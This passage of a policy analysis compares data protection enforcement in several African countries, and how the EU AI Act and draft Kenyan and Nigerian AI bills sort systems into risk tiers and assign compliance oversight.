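| FT Rams Consulting (marketing emails) | Private | R100,000 | Unpaid; Regulator went to court |

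The education case concerned the yearly printing of school-leaving results in newspapers. The Regulator found that this broke POPIA, but the court held that the published lists didn't identify anyone. The case was probably a poor use of a small legal budget, though the Regulator values such disputes because South Africa has so little case law on the Act. The Regulator's performance plan lists a shortage of money for litigation as a threat and suggests settling cases where necessary.

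Nigeria has issued the largest fines. Its Commission fined MultiChoice, the pay-television company, ₦766.2 million (about $500,000) in July 2025 for intrusive handling of personal data. After a first year spent mostly on raising awareness, the Commission opened investigations into 1,369 organisations in banking, insurance, pensions and gaming in 2025, according to TechCabal. The annual report's figure of 146 investigations for the same year must cover a narrower category. BusinessDay reported that 246 completed investigations had led to 11 enforcement actions. The Commission describes its approach as "restorative rather than punitive", and the Act lets it accept a remedial fee in place of a penalty.

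In July 2025, a Ugandan court jailed a director of a digital lender for using personal data without consent, the first criminal conviction under the country's data protection law, WeeTracker reported.

### Nigeria's case against Meta

Nigeria's competition agency, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, imposed the continent's biggest penalty in July 2024, when it fined Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, $220 million after an investigation lasting about three years. Writers often cite the fine as proof that African data regulators now enforce the law, as AlgeriaTech did, but the data protection authority had a supporting role. The case began with the privacy policy that WhatsApp pressed on its users in 2021. The agency found that Meta had abused its dominant position by giving Nigerians no real choice about how it shared their data, and had treated them worse than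 users in places with comparable laws, such as Europe. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025.

Nigeria's use of the comparison with Europe is the best evidence so far that a borrowed law can help a regulator. Once Nigeria had rules like the EU's, its officials could ask Meta why it treated Nigerians worse than Europeans. They also needed the leverage that came with a population of well over 200 million. When Meta warned in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, the authorities didn't back down, but a country with ten million people might have had to.

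In a separate case about targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram, the data protection Commission fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025. Meta challenged this in court, and the two sides announced a settlement in October. At 2025 exchange rates, the fine was worth nearly ten times the compliance revenue that the Commission reported for the year, so that revenue can't include the full sum.

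The $220 million penalty alone is a poor basis for judging the GDPR model, because the agency that won it had competition powers as well as data rules. Most African data protection authorities have only the data rules.

### Private firms and state bodies compared

In Nigeria, enforcement falls mainly on companies. Meta and MultiChoice are private, as are nearly all organisations in the sectors that the Commission investigated in bulk. Of the 2,224 audits it broke down by sector, 897 came from finance and 42 from the public sector. Many companies have received training, but some of them have also been fined. State bodies have mostly received training, including a course for 40,000 civil servants in Benue State, and in 2025 the President ordered all ministries and agencies to comply with the Act.

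Kenya's data protection office audits public bodies more often than it penalises them. In 2024/25, it audited 31 public bodies and 15 private ones, missing its target for private audits because some firms couldn't afford the accredited auditors. Its best-known penalties all went to private organisations.

South Africa is the exception. Four of the six fines described above went to state bodies, including the two largest. The Regulator is also investigating the National Credit Regulator, the state-owned Land Bank and a provincial government department, as well as Truecaller, Pick n Pay and Standard Bank. In 2026 it issued an enforcement notice against the South African Bureau of Standards after a ransomware attack exposed known but unpatched security flaws. As the national standards body, the Bureau would probably help to write the technical standards for any South African AI law.

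### Why enforcement falls short

Yilma and Mutung'u suggest that these laws work badly perhaps because governments copied them without regard to local conditions. The evidence for this is strongest at the complaint stage, where the process starts. The GDPR model relies heavily on individuals who know their rights and complain, and complaint rates suggest that few Africans do. Nigeria's Commission has to reach people who speak more than 250 languages and has translated the Act into three.

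Copying explains weak penalties much less convincingly, because several of the weaknesses come from departures from the European text. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kenya's law also sets a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, but Parliament limited fines to the lower of the two, so any firm with a turnover above KSh 500 million faces the same ceiling of KSh 5 million. South Africa's rule that an organisation must usually disobey a notice before it pays a fine isn't in the GDPR either. South Africa's Law Reform Commission studied the subject for years before Parliament acted, as critics of copying recommend, but the country's Regulator still has too few staff. A fairer test would compare a close copy with a reworked law in two countries whose authorities have similar staffing and independence.

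Some of the shortfall is because the authorities are young. South Africa's Regulator began collecting fines only recently, and Kenya's office opened three regional branches in 2024/25. If age were the main problem, the oldest authorities should be the best enforcers. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing older authorities, such as Tunisia's or Senegal's, with Kenya's on enforcement per complaint and per unit of budget, though such a study would be cheap.

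The data protection authorities in Kenya and South Africa are short of money and often say so. But a shortage of money should weaken enforcement against everyone, and a bigger budget should produce more decisions within a year or two. South Africa offers a way to check the effect of a bigger budget, since its Regulator's funding has risen while its target for timely decisions has dropped.

Weak enforcement would look different if the cause were a reluctant government. Access Now, a digital rights group, blamed weak implementation mainly on exemptions in the laws and on authorities' lack of independence, according to IAPP's *Evaluating African nations comprehensive privacy laws and their implementation*. If that is right, companies will pay fines and ministries won't, even for similar breaches. Nigeria's record fits this pattern and Kenya's partly does. South Africa's Regulator does fine the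 state, but much of the difficulty comes afterwards, in court.

The best evidence would therefore come from comparing how a single authority treats public and private bodies. If a public hospital and a private clinic both leak medical records, the same staff investigate them under the same law and on the same budget. If the outcomes consistently differ, that can't easily be explained by the law being copied or the authority being new or poor. Politics could explain it, but there is also a reasonable argument against fining public bodies, because the money only moves between government accounts. The GDPR itself lets member states exempt public bodies from fines. Kenya's annual report separates public from private bodies in its audits but not in its penalties.

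Kenya may soon provide another test. Its first Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, took office on 16 November 2020 for a single six-year term, which has just ended. How quickly the government picks a successor, and whether that person is willing to fine a ministry, will be better evidence of its intentions than the text of the Act.

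## How AI systems are sorted into risk tiers in the EU Act and in African drafts

Some of the weak penalties in African data protection laws come from changes that local drafters made to the European text. Drafters of AI laws have changed much more, above all the rules for deciding which risk tier a system belongs to, on which most of the other duties depend. Kenya's bill keeps the EU's four tiers but leaves out nearly all the detail a company would need to work out where its product belongs. Nigeria's bill doesn't name any tiers.

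### How the EU sorts a system

In the EU the provider sorts its own system, and no official has to approve the result. The provider works through the Act in order, starting with the practices that Article 5 bans. The original list has eight entries:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
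- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of them
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live face recognition by the police in public places, with exceptions

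The 2026 omnibus added the two bans on sexual images. Most of the bans describe a use and the harm it does, so the same software may be legal for one customer and illegal for another. The police exceptions are the most detailed. Officers may use live face recognition to find a missing or abducted person, to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate a suspect in certain serious crimes. The country must first pass a law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in emergencies. Although the list is specific, the European Commission needed about 140 pages of guidelines in 2025 to explain it.

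If Article 5 doesn't apply, the provider checks whether the system is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Such a system is high-risk only if the product's rules already require an outside body to check the product before sale. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease usually meets that condition.

Annex III covers eight areas and lists specific uses within each. In education, for example, it lists software that decides admissions, marks students' work, chooses their level of schooling or watches for cheating in exams. It doesn't list timetabling software. Agriculture doesn't appear in the annex. Healthcare isn't one of the eight areas, but the annex does list software that sorts emergency patients by urgency or decides who qualifies for public health services.

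A provider whose system is on the list can still claim an exception under Article 6(3), if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One of four conditions must hold:

1. The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
2. It improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a letter.
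3. It looks for departures from a person's earlier pattern of decisions, and doesn't replace that person's judgment without proper human review.
4. It only prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by translating the papers.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses their data to evaluate things like their finances, health or behaviour. A provider that claims the exception must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and show those reasons to the national authority on request. The authority can later overrule the provider. The Commission can change Annex III as uses of AI change, subject to set criteria and to objections from the European Parliament or member states, but changing the list of bans requires new legislation.

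Companies sort their own systems under this procedure, so the regulator has little work to do at the start. But companies have an obvious reason to interpret the exception generously, and even those acting in good faith will often be unsure which tier applies. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to sort 106 business systems under a draft of the Act and couldn't determine the tier of 40% of them. The Commission was supposed to publish examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk by February 2026 but missed the deadline.

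The register of exempted systems in effect lists the companies that have decided the strictest rules don't apply to them, so a small authority with little time for inspections could start there. Neither Kenya's nor Nigeria's drafters copied the register.

### Kenya's bill

The sponsor of Kenya's bill meant it to align with the EU Act, according to The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*. The bill's definition of AI follows the EU's closely, but adds any technology that performs "tasks typically requiring human intelligence", including automated decision-making. The preamble to the EU Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Kenya's bill could therefore cover a lender's spreadsheet that rejects everyone below a fixed income, which the EU Act does not cover.

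Under clause 25(1) of Kenya's draft, the AI Commissioner classifies systems by the risk they pose to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or societal welfare. This could mean that the Commissioner assigns each product a tier, or that the Commissioner sets general categories and companies place themselves. The drafters probably had general categories in mind, because clause 25(2) requires the minister for ICT (the Cabinet Secretary) to prescribe them by regulation on the Commissioner's advice. But other clauses refer to systems "classified" as an unacceptable risk, as though someone had already ruled on each one. Ruling on each product would overwhelm a new office. Even the established data protection office reviewed only 76 impact assessments in 2024/25.

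Under either reading, the sorting cannot start at once. Clause 2 defines a high-risk system as one that poses significant risks "as prescribed by regulations", so the high-risk duties do not apply to anything definite until the minister makes those regulations. The bill sets no deadline for making them. Kenya passed its Data Protection Act in November 2019 and issued the main regulations about two years later.

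#### The ban on "severe threats"

The bill has no equivalent of Article 5 of the EU Act. Its top tier is for "systems that pose severe threats", and clause 25(3) prohibits any system in that tier. But the tier would be empty until the minister placed systems in it, so the law would ban nothing on the day it took effect. Until then, social scoring and live face recognition by the police, which EU lawmakers argued over for years, would be legal. Police face recognition would more naturally fall into the high-risk tier, where it would be allowed, because clause 25 lists security among the high-risk sectors.

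The minister would also set the exceptions to the ban. Under clause 35(1)(a), a person who deploys or operates an unacceptable-risk system commits an offence "except in circumstances prescribed by regulations". The EU's exceptions are in the Act itself, so the public could read them and object before lawmakers voted. In Kenya the minister could write an exception for the government's own face recognition after the vote, without requiring a judge to approve each use. The offence also does not cover selling a banned system.

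Kenya's constitution might limit this power. Article 94(6) requires any Act that delegates lawmaking power to specify the power's purpose and limits, and the principles and standards that apply. Clause 25 gives the minister some guidance by listing types of harm to consider, but "severe threats" is a vague standard for a crime that carries up to two years in prison. Ministers must also lay regulations before Parliament, which can annul them.

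#### Whole sectors as high-risk

The high-risk tier in Kenya's draft covers "systems used in critical sectors". The Parliament of Kenya's digest names seven of them, from healthcare and agriculture to public administration. Taken literally, the tier includes a bank's spam filter and a hospital canteen's stock-control program. The draft keeps the names of the EU's sensitive areas but omits the specific uses within them and the exception for minor tasks. Kenya's share of high-risk systems would be far larger than the 5 to 15 per cent expected in the EU, because hardly any business is completely outside those seven sectors.

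A careful minister could fix much of this. Clause 2 limits the tier to systems with significant risks, and clause 36 allows regulations with detailed criteria and examples, so the minister could restore the EU's exception. Oraro recommended guidance that defines each tier and gives examples. CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem* similarly criticised the bill for setting no clear criteria based on the AI that Kenyans already use.

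Agriculture is the drafters' most interesting addition, and Latif, who thinks the sectors suit Kenya, has a good case here. Farming produces about a fifth of Kenya's national income, and many families depend on one or two harvests a year. An app that mistakes a maize disease for drought can leave a household without most of its food and cash, while a European farmer is more likely to have insurance and an adviser to call. But this supports listing particular uses, such as advice on pesticides or decisions about crop insurance, because a program that plans tractor routes doesn't need a human rights impact assessment.

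#### What the lower tiers change

Kenya's bill has four tiers, but the lowest two, limited risk and minimal risk, have no duties of their own and differ only in name unless the regulations distinguish them. Clause 28 requires providers and deployers in all tiers to disclose a system's purpose and limits, how far it automates decisions, and what they do about bias. A spam filter carries almost no duties in the EU, but in Kenya its provider would have to explain its measures against bias.

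The EU Act divides its high-risk duties between providers and deployers, but clause 26 of Kenya's bill gives one list to "a provider or deployer". One duty is to keep records of the system's training data and performance for at least five years. A clinic that rents software from a foreign company has no way to get the training data. If "or" means that either party can meet the duty, the clinic may be safe, but then it's unclear which of them the Commissioner should pursue when neither does.

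Clause 26 of Kenya's draft also requires a human rights impact assessment for every high-risk system, while the EU Act requires its equivalent only from certain deployers. This stricter requirement may not have been deliberate.

#### Leftovers from other laws

Parts of the bill come from existing Kenyan law. Clause 22, on the office's budget, allows reserve funds for matters that "the Data Commissioner may deem fit". The Data Commissioner is a different official who enforces the Data Protection Act, so the drafters apparently copied the clause from that Act and forgot to change the title. Oraro also noticed that the AI Commissioner's required qualifications match the Data Commissioner's. The bill takes its risk tiers from the EU, but much of the office that would run them is copied from one Kenya set up six years ago. Copying the office makes sense because Kenyan officials and judges already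 know how that kind of office works.

Clause 28(2) requires the "user" of a system to offer human review when an automated decision seriously affects someone. But clause 2 defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it, so a person refused a loan by the system would also have to offer the review. This mistake may be left over from the European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, which called the organisation using a system its "user". The final Act changed the word to "deployer".

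The cross-references are wrong too. Clause 35 creates the offences, but its penalties apply to offences under "section 34", which contains none, and it refers to the workforce assessment in clause 33 as section 32. Someone probably inserted a clause late and didn't update the references. These errors are easy to fix, but they suggest that few people had read the bill closely before the Senate published it, and Berkowitz and colleagues' test of an informed choice depends on close reading.

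#### The case for leaving the details to a minister

Leaving the tiers to be defined later by regulation has advantages. Kenya's Commissioner could study how lenders and hospitals use AI before recommending where to draw the lines between tiers, while the EU had to write most of its list before the popular chatbots existed. The rules would also be quicker to change. The EU needed an amending law to ban software that makes sexual images of people without their consent, while a Kenyan minister could do the same with a short regulation.

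But this approach depends heavily on state capacity. The draft leaves the hardest task, deciding which uses are dangerous enough to ban or control, to an office that doesn't exist yet and has no guaranteed budget. A country with a weak regulator has good reason to put a short, specific list in the Act instead, because companies and courts can apply a list even when the Commissioner's post is vacant.

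### Nigeria's bill

Nigeria's rules on AI are one chapter of a much larger bill on the digital economy and online government. In the text published by Nigeria's National Assembly, sections 63 to 69 contain the general AI rules. They apply to "artificial intelligence agents", which here seems to mean the companies and other bodies that provide or operate AI systems. (Most people now use "AI agent" for software that acts on its own.)

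Section 63 sets out principles for anyone who develops or uses AI, including fairness, transparency, safety, accountability, and a way to contest decisions and get a remedy. Section 64 turns these into eleven duties, including managing risk, assessing impacts, telling users how a system works, reducing discrimination, and allowing human oversight where people's rights are at serious risk.

Section 64(2) scales the duties to the system's risk, its stage of development and the "technical and economic capacity" of the company. Under section 65, the bill's Regulatory Agency may classify AI by risk level if the minister approves, but it doesn't have to. These sections don't list high-risk uses or banned practices, though section 67 lets the agency order a company to suspend any activity that poses an imminent or serious risk.

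Nigeria's rules can work without tiers. A company has duties from the start and judges for itself how far they go. If the agency investigates, the company finds out whether it judged correctly. This avoids Kenya's long wait for regulations, but it leaves a small company to guess what a "proportionate" impact assessment looks like. Scaling duties to a company's means helps start-ups, but a borrower denied credit because of a faulty score suffers as much whether the lender is large or small.

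Nigeria's drafters seem to have borrowed the EU's method for writing a high-risk list, but not the list itself. Section 65 of the Nigerian draft lists eight factors for the agency to weigh, and six have close counterparts in Article 7 of the EU Act, which guides the Commission when it adds uses to Annex III. These six include how widely people use a system, how severe and reversible the harm is, how much the system does without human control, and whether it affects vulnerable groups.

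Much of the rest looks British. The first five principles match the five in the British government's 2023 white paper on AI. Several of the agency's functions in section 66, including horizon-scanning and helping innovators to "get new technologies to market", repeat almost word for word a private member's bill that Lord Holmes introduced in the House of Lords in 2023. That bill lapsed at the next general election. The term "artificial intelligence agent" and the rule on liability for "moral damages" resemble Brazil's AI bill. Moral damages come from the civil-law tradition, not the English law that Nigeria inherited.

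Nigeria's drafters seem to have compared several models, which is roughly what Berkowitz and colleagues meant by receptive borrowing. But this approach gives up much of the practical benefit Almada saw in copying the EU, which is that a small regulator can use European guidance and court rulings for free. Kenya's officials could use some of that material because many of their definitions are the EU's. Nigeria's officials could use much less of it, and the British and Brazilian bills they would need to consult have no enforcement record.

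### Ethiopia, South Africa and the African Union

Ethiopia's draft law, as Yilma and Mutung'u describe it, is closer to Kenya's bill than to Nigeria's. It will matter who sorts systems into tiers, because Ethiopia's AI Institute could use the tiers against its own competitors. A fixed list in the statute would reduce that danger by giving the Institute less discretion.

South Africa started with a policy, which its government published in draft in April 2026. The draft set out intentions but put no duties on companies, so nobody could use it to sort AI products into risk tiers. The communications minister reportedly withdrew it within weeks because some of its academic references didn't exist and had probably come from an AI tool.

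Unlike the EU Act, the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which member states endorsed in 2024, broadly groups risks by kind, such as damage to the environment, flaws in AI systems like bias, and wider effects on jobs, inequality and African cultures. A company can't tell from these groups what it must do, but they could help a government write its own list of high-risk uses, because they include harms that the EU's annex leaves out, such as a language tool that works badly in most of a country's languages. The strategy isn't binding and doesn't require member states to adopt the EU's tiers.

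### Sorting a clinic chatbot and a credit-scoring tool

Take a chatbot that books appointments for a private clinic. It asks for a name and a time, and offers a free slot.

In the EU this is a limited-risk system. It isn't a medical device, and it doesn't fall under any of the uses listed in Annex III. The provider has to design it so that patients know they are dealing with a machine. If the clinic later bought a version that asked about symptoms and decided who should see a doctor urgently, the product would probably count as a medical device, and its provider would then have to follow the high-risk rules.

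In Kenya, a literal reading of clause 25 makes the same chatbot high-risk because it is used in healthcare. The provider or the clinic would have to assess its risks and its effect on human rights, and keep five years of records. The provider would also have to report to the Commissioner every year. If the chatbot was likely to affect a receptionist's job, clause 33 would require a workforce impact assessment and a retraining plan. The chatbot might also break clause 32, which requires designers to enhance human capabilities and not replace them. The minister could sensibly exempt such a tool by regulation, but until then the clinic's lawyer could only advise caution.

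In Nigeria the provider would probably need to do little more than explain what the chatbot is for, protect patients' data and give a contact address. No rule determines whether this is enough, but few investigators would object.

The credit-scoring tool is harder to classify. A mobile lender might use phone records and past repayments to decide whether to lend to someone, and how much.

An AI system that a lender uses to score people's credit is clearly high-risk in the EU, because Annex III names systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The lender can't use the exception for minor tasks, since scoring someone's finances is profiling. The Annex III entry doesn't cover tools that only detect fraud or tools that score companies. The lender's high-risk duties won't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

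Kenya's bill would also classify the credit tool as high-risk, because finance is one of its sectors. It would put the fraud detector and the company-scoring tool in the same tier. The broad tier does little harm here, since lenders can afford a risk assessment more easily than a clinic can, and Latif's main worry about Kenyan AI was the mobile lenders. But the bill doesn't indicate that the credit tool deserves the Commissioner's attention before the chatbot. Both are in the same tier and require the same paperwork, so a small office would have to set its own priorities.

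Under Nigeria's bill, the lender has to assess the tool's impact, check for indirect discrimination and allow human oversight, all in proportion to the risk and the lender's means. A lender could reasonably argue that a small loan poses little risk, but a borrower could answer that being refused one means being unable to pay a term's school fees. Without a list of high-risk uses, the agency or a court would have to settle this for each lender.

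### What the drafters copied, dropped and added

| | EU Act | Kenya's bill | Nigeria's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Bans, high-risk rules and transparency rules | Four named tiers | None named |
| Banned practices | Ten, listed in the Act | "Severe threats", for the minister to define | None listed; the agency can suspend dangerous activities |
| High-risk uses | Specific uses in eight areas, plus some regulated products | Seven whole sectors | None listed |
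| Exception for minor tasks | Yes, and the provider must register | None, though regulations could add one | None, but duties shrink with the risk |
| Who sorts first | The provider | The Commissioner, under the minister's regulations | The company, until the agency classifies |
| Who can change the tiers | The Commission for high-risk uses, lawmakers for bans | The minister | The agency, with the minister's approval |

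Kenya's draft copies the shorter parts of the EU Act, which are the names of the tiers, the definitions of provider and deployer, and a summary of the high-risk duties. It leaves out the longer provisions that let a company work out which tier its systems belong in. The additions mostly concern local politics and everyday harm. They cover agriculture, the effect on jobs, consent for the use of someone's face or voice, and a register that includes systems used by county governments.

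Kenya's drafters left out the list of banned practices but kept the plan for a new office. The simplest explanation may be haste, which the leftover titles and wrong cross-references support. Isomorphic mimicry explains the pattern a little better than Kahn-Freund's scale does, since the tiers and the Commissioner are what a visitor would notice. On Kahn-Freund's scale, institutions are harder to transfer than standards for treating individuals. A list of banned practices is easy to copy, protects individuals directly and needs no institution, so on that scale it should have transferred more easily than the office.

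Section 73 of Nigeria's draft gives Nigerian-registered start-ups and other local businesses priority in the regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. This partly copies the EU, whose sandboxes also favour small firms, but Nigeria's drafters added the emphasis on local ownership and research.

### The drafts in December 2026

None of the Kenyan, Ethiopian or South African drafts has become law, and Yilma and Mutung'u's 2026 survey listed Nigeria as still considering legislation. Nigeria's bill needs the approval of both houses and the President's signature. Unfinished bills normally lapse when an Assembly's term ends, and the current term ends in June 2027.

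Kenya's bill has the most complete public history. An earlier proposal, the Robotics and AI Society Bill, never progressed. In 2025, MP Marianne Kitany introduced a motion calling for a regulatory framework. Senator Nyamu's bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026 and went to the Senate's ICT committee, which collected public comments until early May. On 10 August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a Kenyan bill tracker entry, still listed it as awaiting a second reading, with no recorded vote.

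The committee then turned against the bill, and the press gives two explanations. In October Ngugi reported that the senators thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector. In December Whitehead reported that the committee wanted legislation to wait for a national AI policy. The two articles probably describe the same decision at different stages, and the reasons are compatible. Meeting the first objection means rewriting the bill, but if the only problem is timing, the bill could come back almost unchanged once the policy exists.

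Ngugi's article is a less reliable guide to the bill. It describes an "AI Authority" that would set standards and run sandboxes, and fines based on a percentage of turnover. The bill creates no such authority, puts the Commissioner in charge of the sandboxes, and caps criminal fines at KSh 5 million (about $39,000). Clause 11 would still allow the minister to introduce turnover-based administrative fines by regulation.

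The tiers explain more of the complaint about heavy rules than the senators' reported reasons suggest. Ngugi describes Kenya's AI sector as start-ups that adapt free tools for agriculture, healthcare, lending and education. Clause 25 classes all four sectors as high-risk, so nearly every company that worried the senators would have faced the full set of duties from its first customer. The EU's version would have left most of them in the lower tiers. In this respect, the bill failed because its drafters copied too little of the EU Act.

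The argument about timing was already familiar. Chepkorir (2026) reported in *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* that the ICT ministry began work on a national policy in November 2025, with partners including the digital rights network KICTANet and the British High Commission, and planned to finish by June 2026. If the committee was still asking people to wait for the policy in December, the ministry has presumably missed that date. Orembo (2026) pointed out in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* that the bill came from a single nominated senator, not the ICT committee, and arrived during the ministry's consultations. CIPIT likewise argued that the policy should have come first. Nyamu belongs to the President's party, so ordinary party rivalry probably wasn't the reason.

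The Senate can still pass the bill despite the committee's recommendation, but few bills recover from one like it. Bills that haven't passed by Kenya's August 2027 election will lapse. If the ministry finishes its policy soon, the government will probably write the next draft, with more technical help. Its drafters will have to decide whether to write the banned practices and high-risk uses into the Act or leave them to the minister again. For now, a Kenyan refused a loan by an algorithm has to rely on the Data Protection Act, which gives people some protection against automated decisions.

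## Who checks that high-risk systems comply

A lender's credit-scoring tool would be high-risk in both the EU and Kenya, so somebody would have to check whether it meets the legal requirements and act if it doesn't. In the EU, several institutions share that work, most of them much older than the AI Act. Kenya's bill gives nearly all of it to the AI Commissioner. Whitehead reported that a Senate committee wants the bill shelved, but whoever writes the next draft will still have to decide who checks compliance and who pays for it.

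### From standards to fines in the EU

The technical standards for high-risk systems are supposed to come from CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations that also write specifications for boilers and electrical equipment. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has officially recognised, its system is presumed to comply. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but few small firms would try.

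For a credit-scoring tool, the provider then carries out the conformity assessment alone. It checks its quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product) and compares its technical file with the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and keeps the paperwork for ten years. Makers of toys and machinery have assessed their own products this way for decades.

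Some products also need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private company approved by a national authority, such as one of Germany's TÜV organisations. These bodies already certify medical devices, so most diagnostic software goes through them. Among the sensitive uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need a certificate, and their providers can assess the systems themselves if they have followed the official standards in full. When standards are late, more of these providers need a certificate.

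The provider must also enter the system in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. After the sale, market surveillance authorities check that the system complies. These are often the same inspectors who remove unsafe products such as toasters from sale, but the country's financial supervisor normally checks a bank's credit tool, and the data protection authority usually checks police systems. Inspectors can demand the technical file, sometimes the source code, and can order the provider to fix or withdraw the system. The provider must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days.

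Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act doesn't require the authority to tell them the outcome. The GDPR does require this of data protection authorities. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Companies can challenge a fine in court.

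In 2026 the courts and product inspectorates were already working, but the parts that needed AI expertise were not ready. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the draft on quality management did not go out for public comment until that October. Lawmakers cited delays in the standards and the national authorities as their reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Certifiers could become another bottleneck. When stricter rules for medical devices took effect in 2021, the EU had too few approved certifiers, and in 2023 it extended some deadlines to the end of 2028.

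Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the omnibus delayed the heavy demands on high-risk systems but left them largely unchanged. If so, the delay helps the institutions more than the companies, which will face roughly the same costs later.

### The same steps in Kenya

| Step | EU | Kenya's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed requirements | European standards organisations | The Commissioner's guidelines |
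| First check | The provider, before sale | The provider or deployer, before deployment |
| Outside certificate | Many regulated products, some biometric systems | None |
| Public register | The provider enters its system | The Commissioner keeps it |
| Inspection | Product inspectors, financial supervisors, data protection authorities | The Commissioner |
| Complaints | The same authorities | The Commissioner |
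| Fines | The authority or a court | A court on conviction, or the Commissioner under future regulations |

Kenya's standards body, the Kenya Bureau of Standards, has appointed foreign companies since 2005 to inspect many imports before shipment, and in 2024 it published a draft code of practice for AI applications. The bill does not mention the Bureau. It leaves guidelines on risk management, security and bias to the Commissioner, who must consult "relevant agencies" on only some of them.

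The firm's own check is less strict than in Europe. Under clause 26, the provider or deployer assesses the system's risks and its effect on human rights, but nobody has to sign a declaration that the system complies. The Commissioner must review the assessments for public-sector systems. A private firm doesn't have to submit its assessment until an inspector asks for it, although providers of high-risk systems must send in a yearly compliance report.

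The register also has a gap. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* describes registration as mandatory. However, the clauses that Oraro reproduces require the Commissioner to keep a register but don't require companies to register. The office could fill the register from the yearly reports, but it would then miss any company that never reports.

Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, pointed out that developers who adapt open-source models can't get the training records that the bill requires them to keep. Ngugi calls this criminalising the impossible, but failing to keep the records may not be a crime under the bill. Clause 35 makes it an offence to deploy a high-risk system without the risk assessment or the mitigation measures, and does not mention missing records. The Commissioner could still impose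 an administrative fine for missing records once regulations allow it.

Clause 35 also targets the wrong party. The offence is *deploying* an unassessed high-risk system, so the clinic that uses the software risks prosecution while the company that sold it may not. In the EU, most of the duties, and therefore most of the exposure to fines, fall on the provider. Kenya's drafters had a practical reason to focus on the deployer, because Ngugi argues that Kenya can exercise authority over foreign companies mainly where somebody uses their tools in Kenya. But Kenya also has authority over local providers, and the offence does not cover them.

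### One office with sixteen functions

Clause 10 gives the Commissioner's office sixteen functions, including a catch-all. Besides auditing and investigating, the office must advise the national and county governments, research job losses and environmental effects, and run regulatory sandboxes. It must also promote the use of AI, so it would support the firms it polices. AI authorities in EU countries also run sandboxes, so combining support with enforcement isn't unusual, but a larger authority can give the two jobs to different people.

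The bill does not rank these functions, and a new office will start with the ones that produce visible results fastest. Excluding salaries, Kenya's data protection office spent over three times as much on publicity and awareness as on investigations. The bill could reserve a share of the budget for inspections at no extra cost.

The clause that lets the office accept gifts does not exclude donations from AI companies, or from foreign governments that want their own rules adopted. The office may also keep funds that "accrue" to it through its work. These probably include fees, which the minister can set by regulation. Fees would make the office less dependent on the Treasury, but would also give it a reason to prefer processing paperwork to shutting down a system.

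Clause 14 could reduce the Commissioner's workload by allowing delegation of powers to any regulator established by an Act of Parliament. The central bank could then inspect lenders' credit tools, and the Commissioner could concentrate on sectors with no capable supervisor. The clause provides no money for the regulator that takes on the work, which may explain why a regulator would refuse the work.

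The appointment process is fairly careful. The Public Service Commission interviews candidates in public and sends three names to the President, whose choice needs Parliament's approval. The Commissioner serves five years and can be reappointed for five more, so a commissioner who wants a second term has a reason to avoid displeasing the government late in the first. The Data Commissioner serves a single six-year term.

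The removal procedure is the weaker part of the design. After investigating a complaint, the Public Service Commission sends its recommendation to the minister for ICT, whose own department may be using AI. The text doesn't require the minister to follow it when advising the President, and "incompetence", one of the five grounds for removal, can be read broadly. Kenya protects its Auditor-General much better. Under Article 251 of the constitution, a tribunal hears the case and the President must follow its recommendation. Parliament could write a similar procedure into an AI law.

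Oraro noticed that the bill names nobody to act as Commissioner during a vacancy. It gives the Public Service Commission 21 days to nominate candidates, but sets the President no deadline for choosing one. The office would also set up the mechanism for appeals against its own decisions, and a company that distrusted it would have to go to court.

### Nigeria's agency and South Africa's sector regulators

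The *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (National Assembly of Nigeria, 2025) would avoid the wait for a new office by giving responsibility for AI to the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which enforced the country's first data protection regulation. NITDA already has staff and a budget, whereas Kenya's data protection regulator started work a year after its law passed and South Africa's about three years after. But AI would be one of NITDA's many responsibilities, since the bill also puts it in charge of digital signatures and information security across the government.

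NITDA would have less legal independence than Kenya's Commissioner. The minister approves any risk tiers and can give the agency general policy directives, which section 82 obliges it to follow. A directive to "support innovation" could discourage an awkward investigation without mentioning it. The agency can choose whether to publish draft regulations for comment.

Nigeria comes closer to the EU than Kenya does in one respect, because NITDA must accredit independent auditors of AI systems and can require a company to undergo an audit. This resembles Nigeria's system of licensed data protection firms, which extend the regulator's reach at companies' expense. Those firms also show the risk of relying on auditors paid by their clients, as the data protection commission still finds privacy notices that organisations have copied without reading. NITDA would need to re-check a sample of audits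 and remove the accreditation of auditors who pass bad systems.

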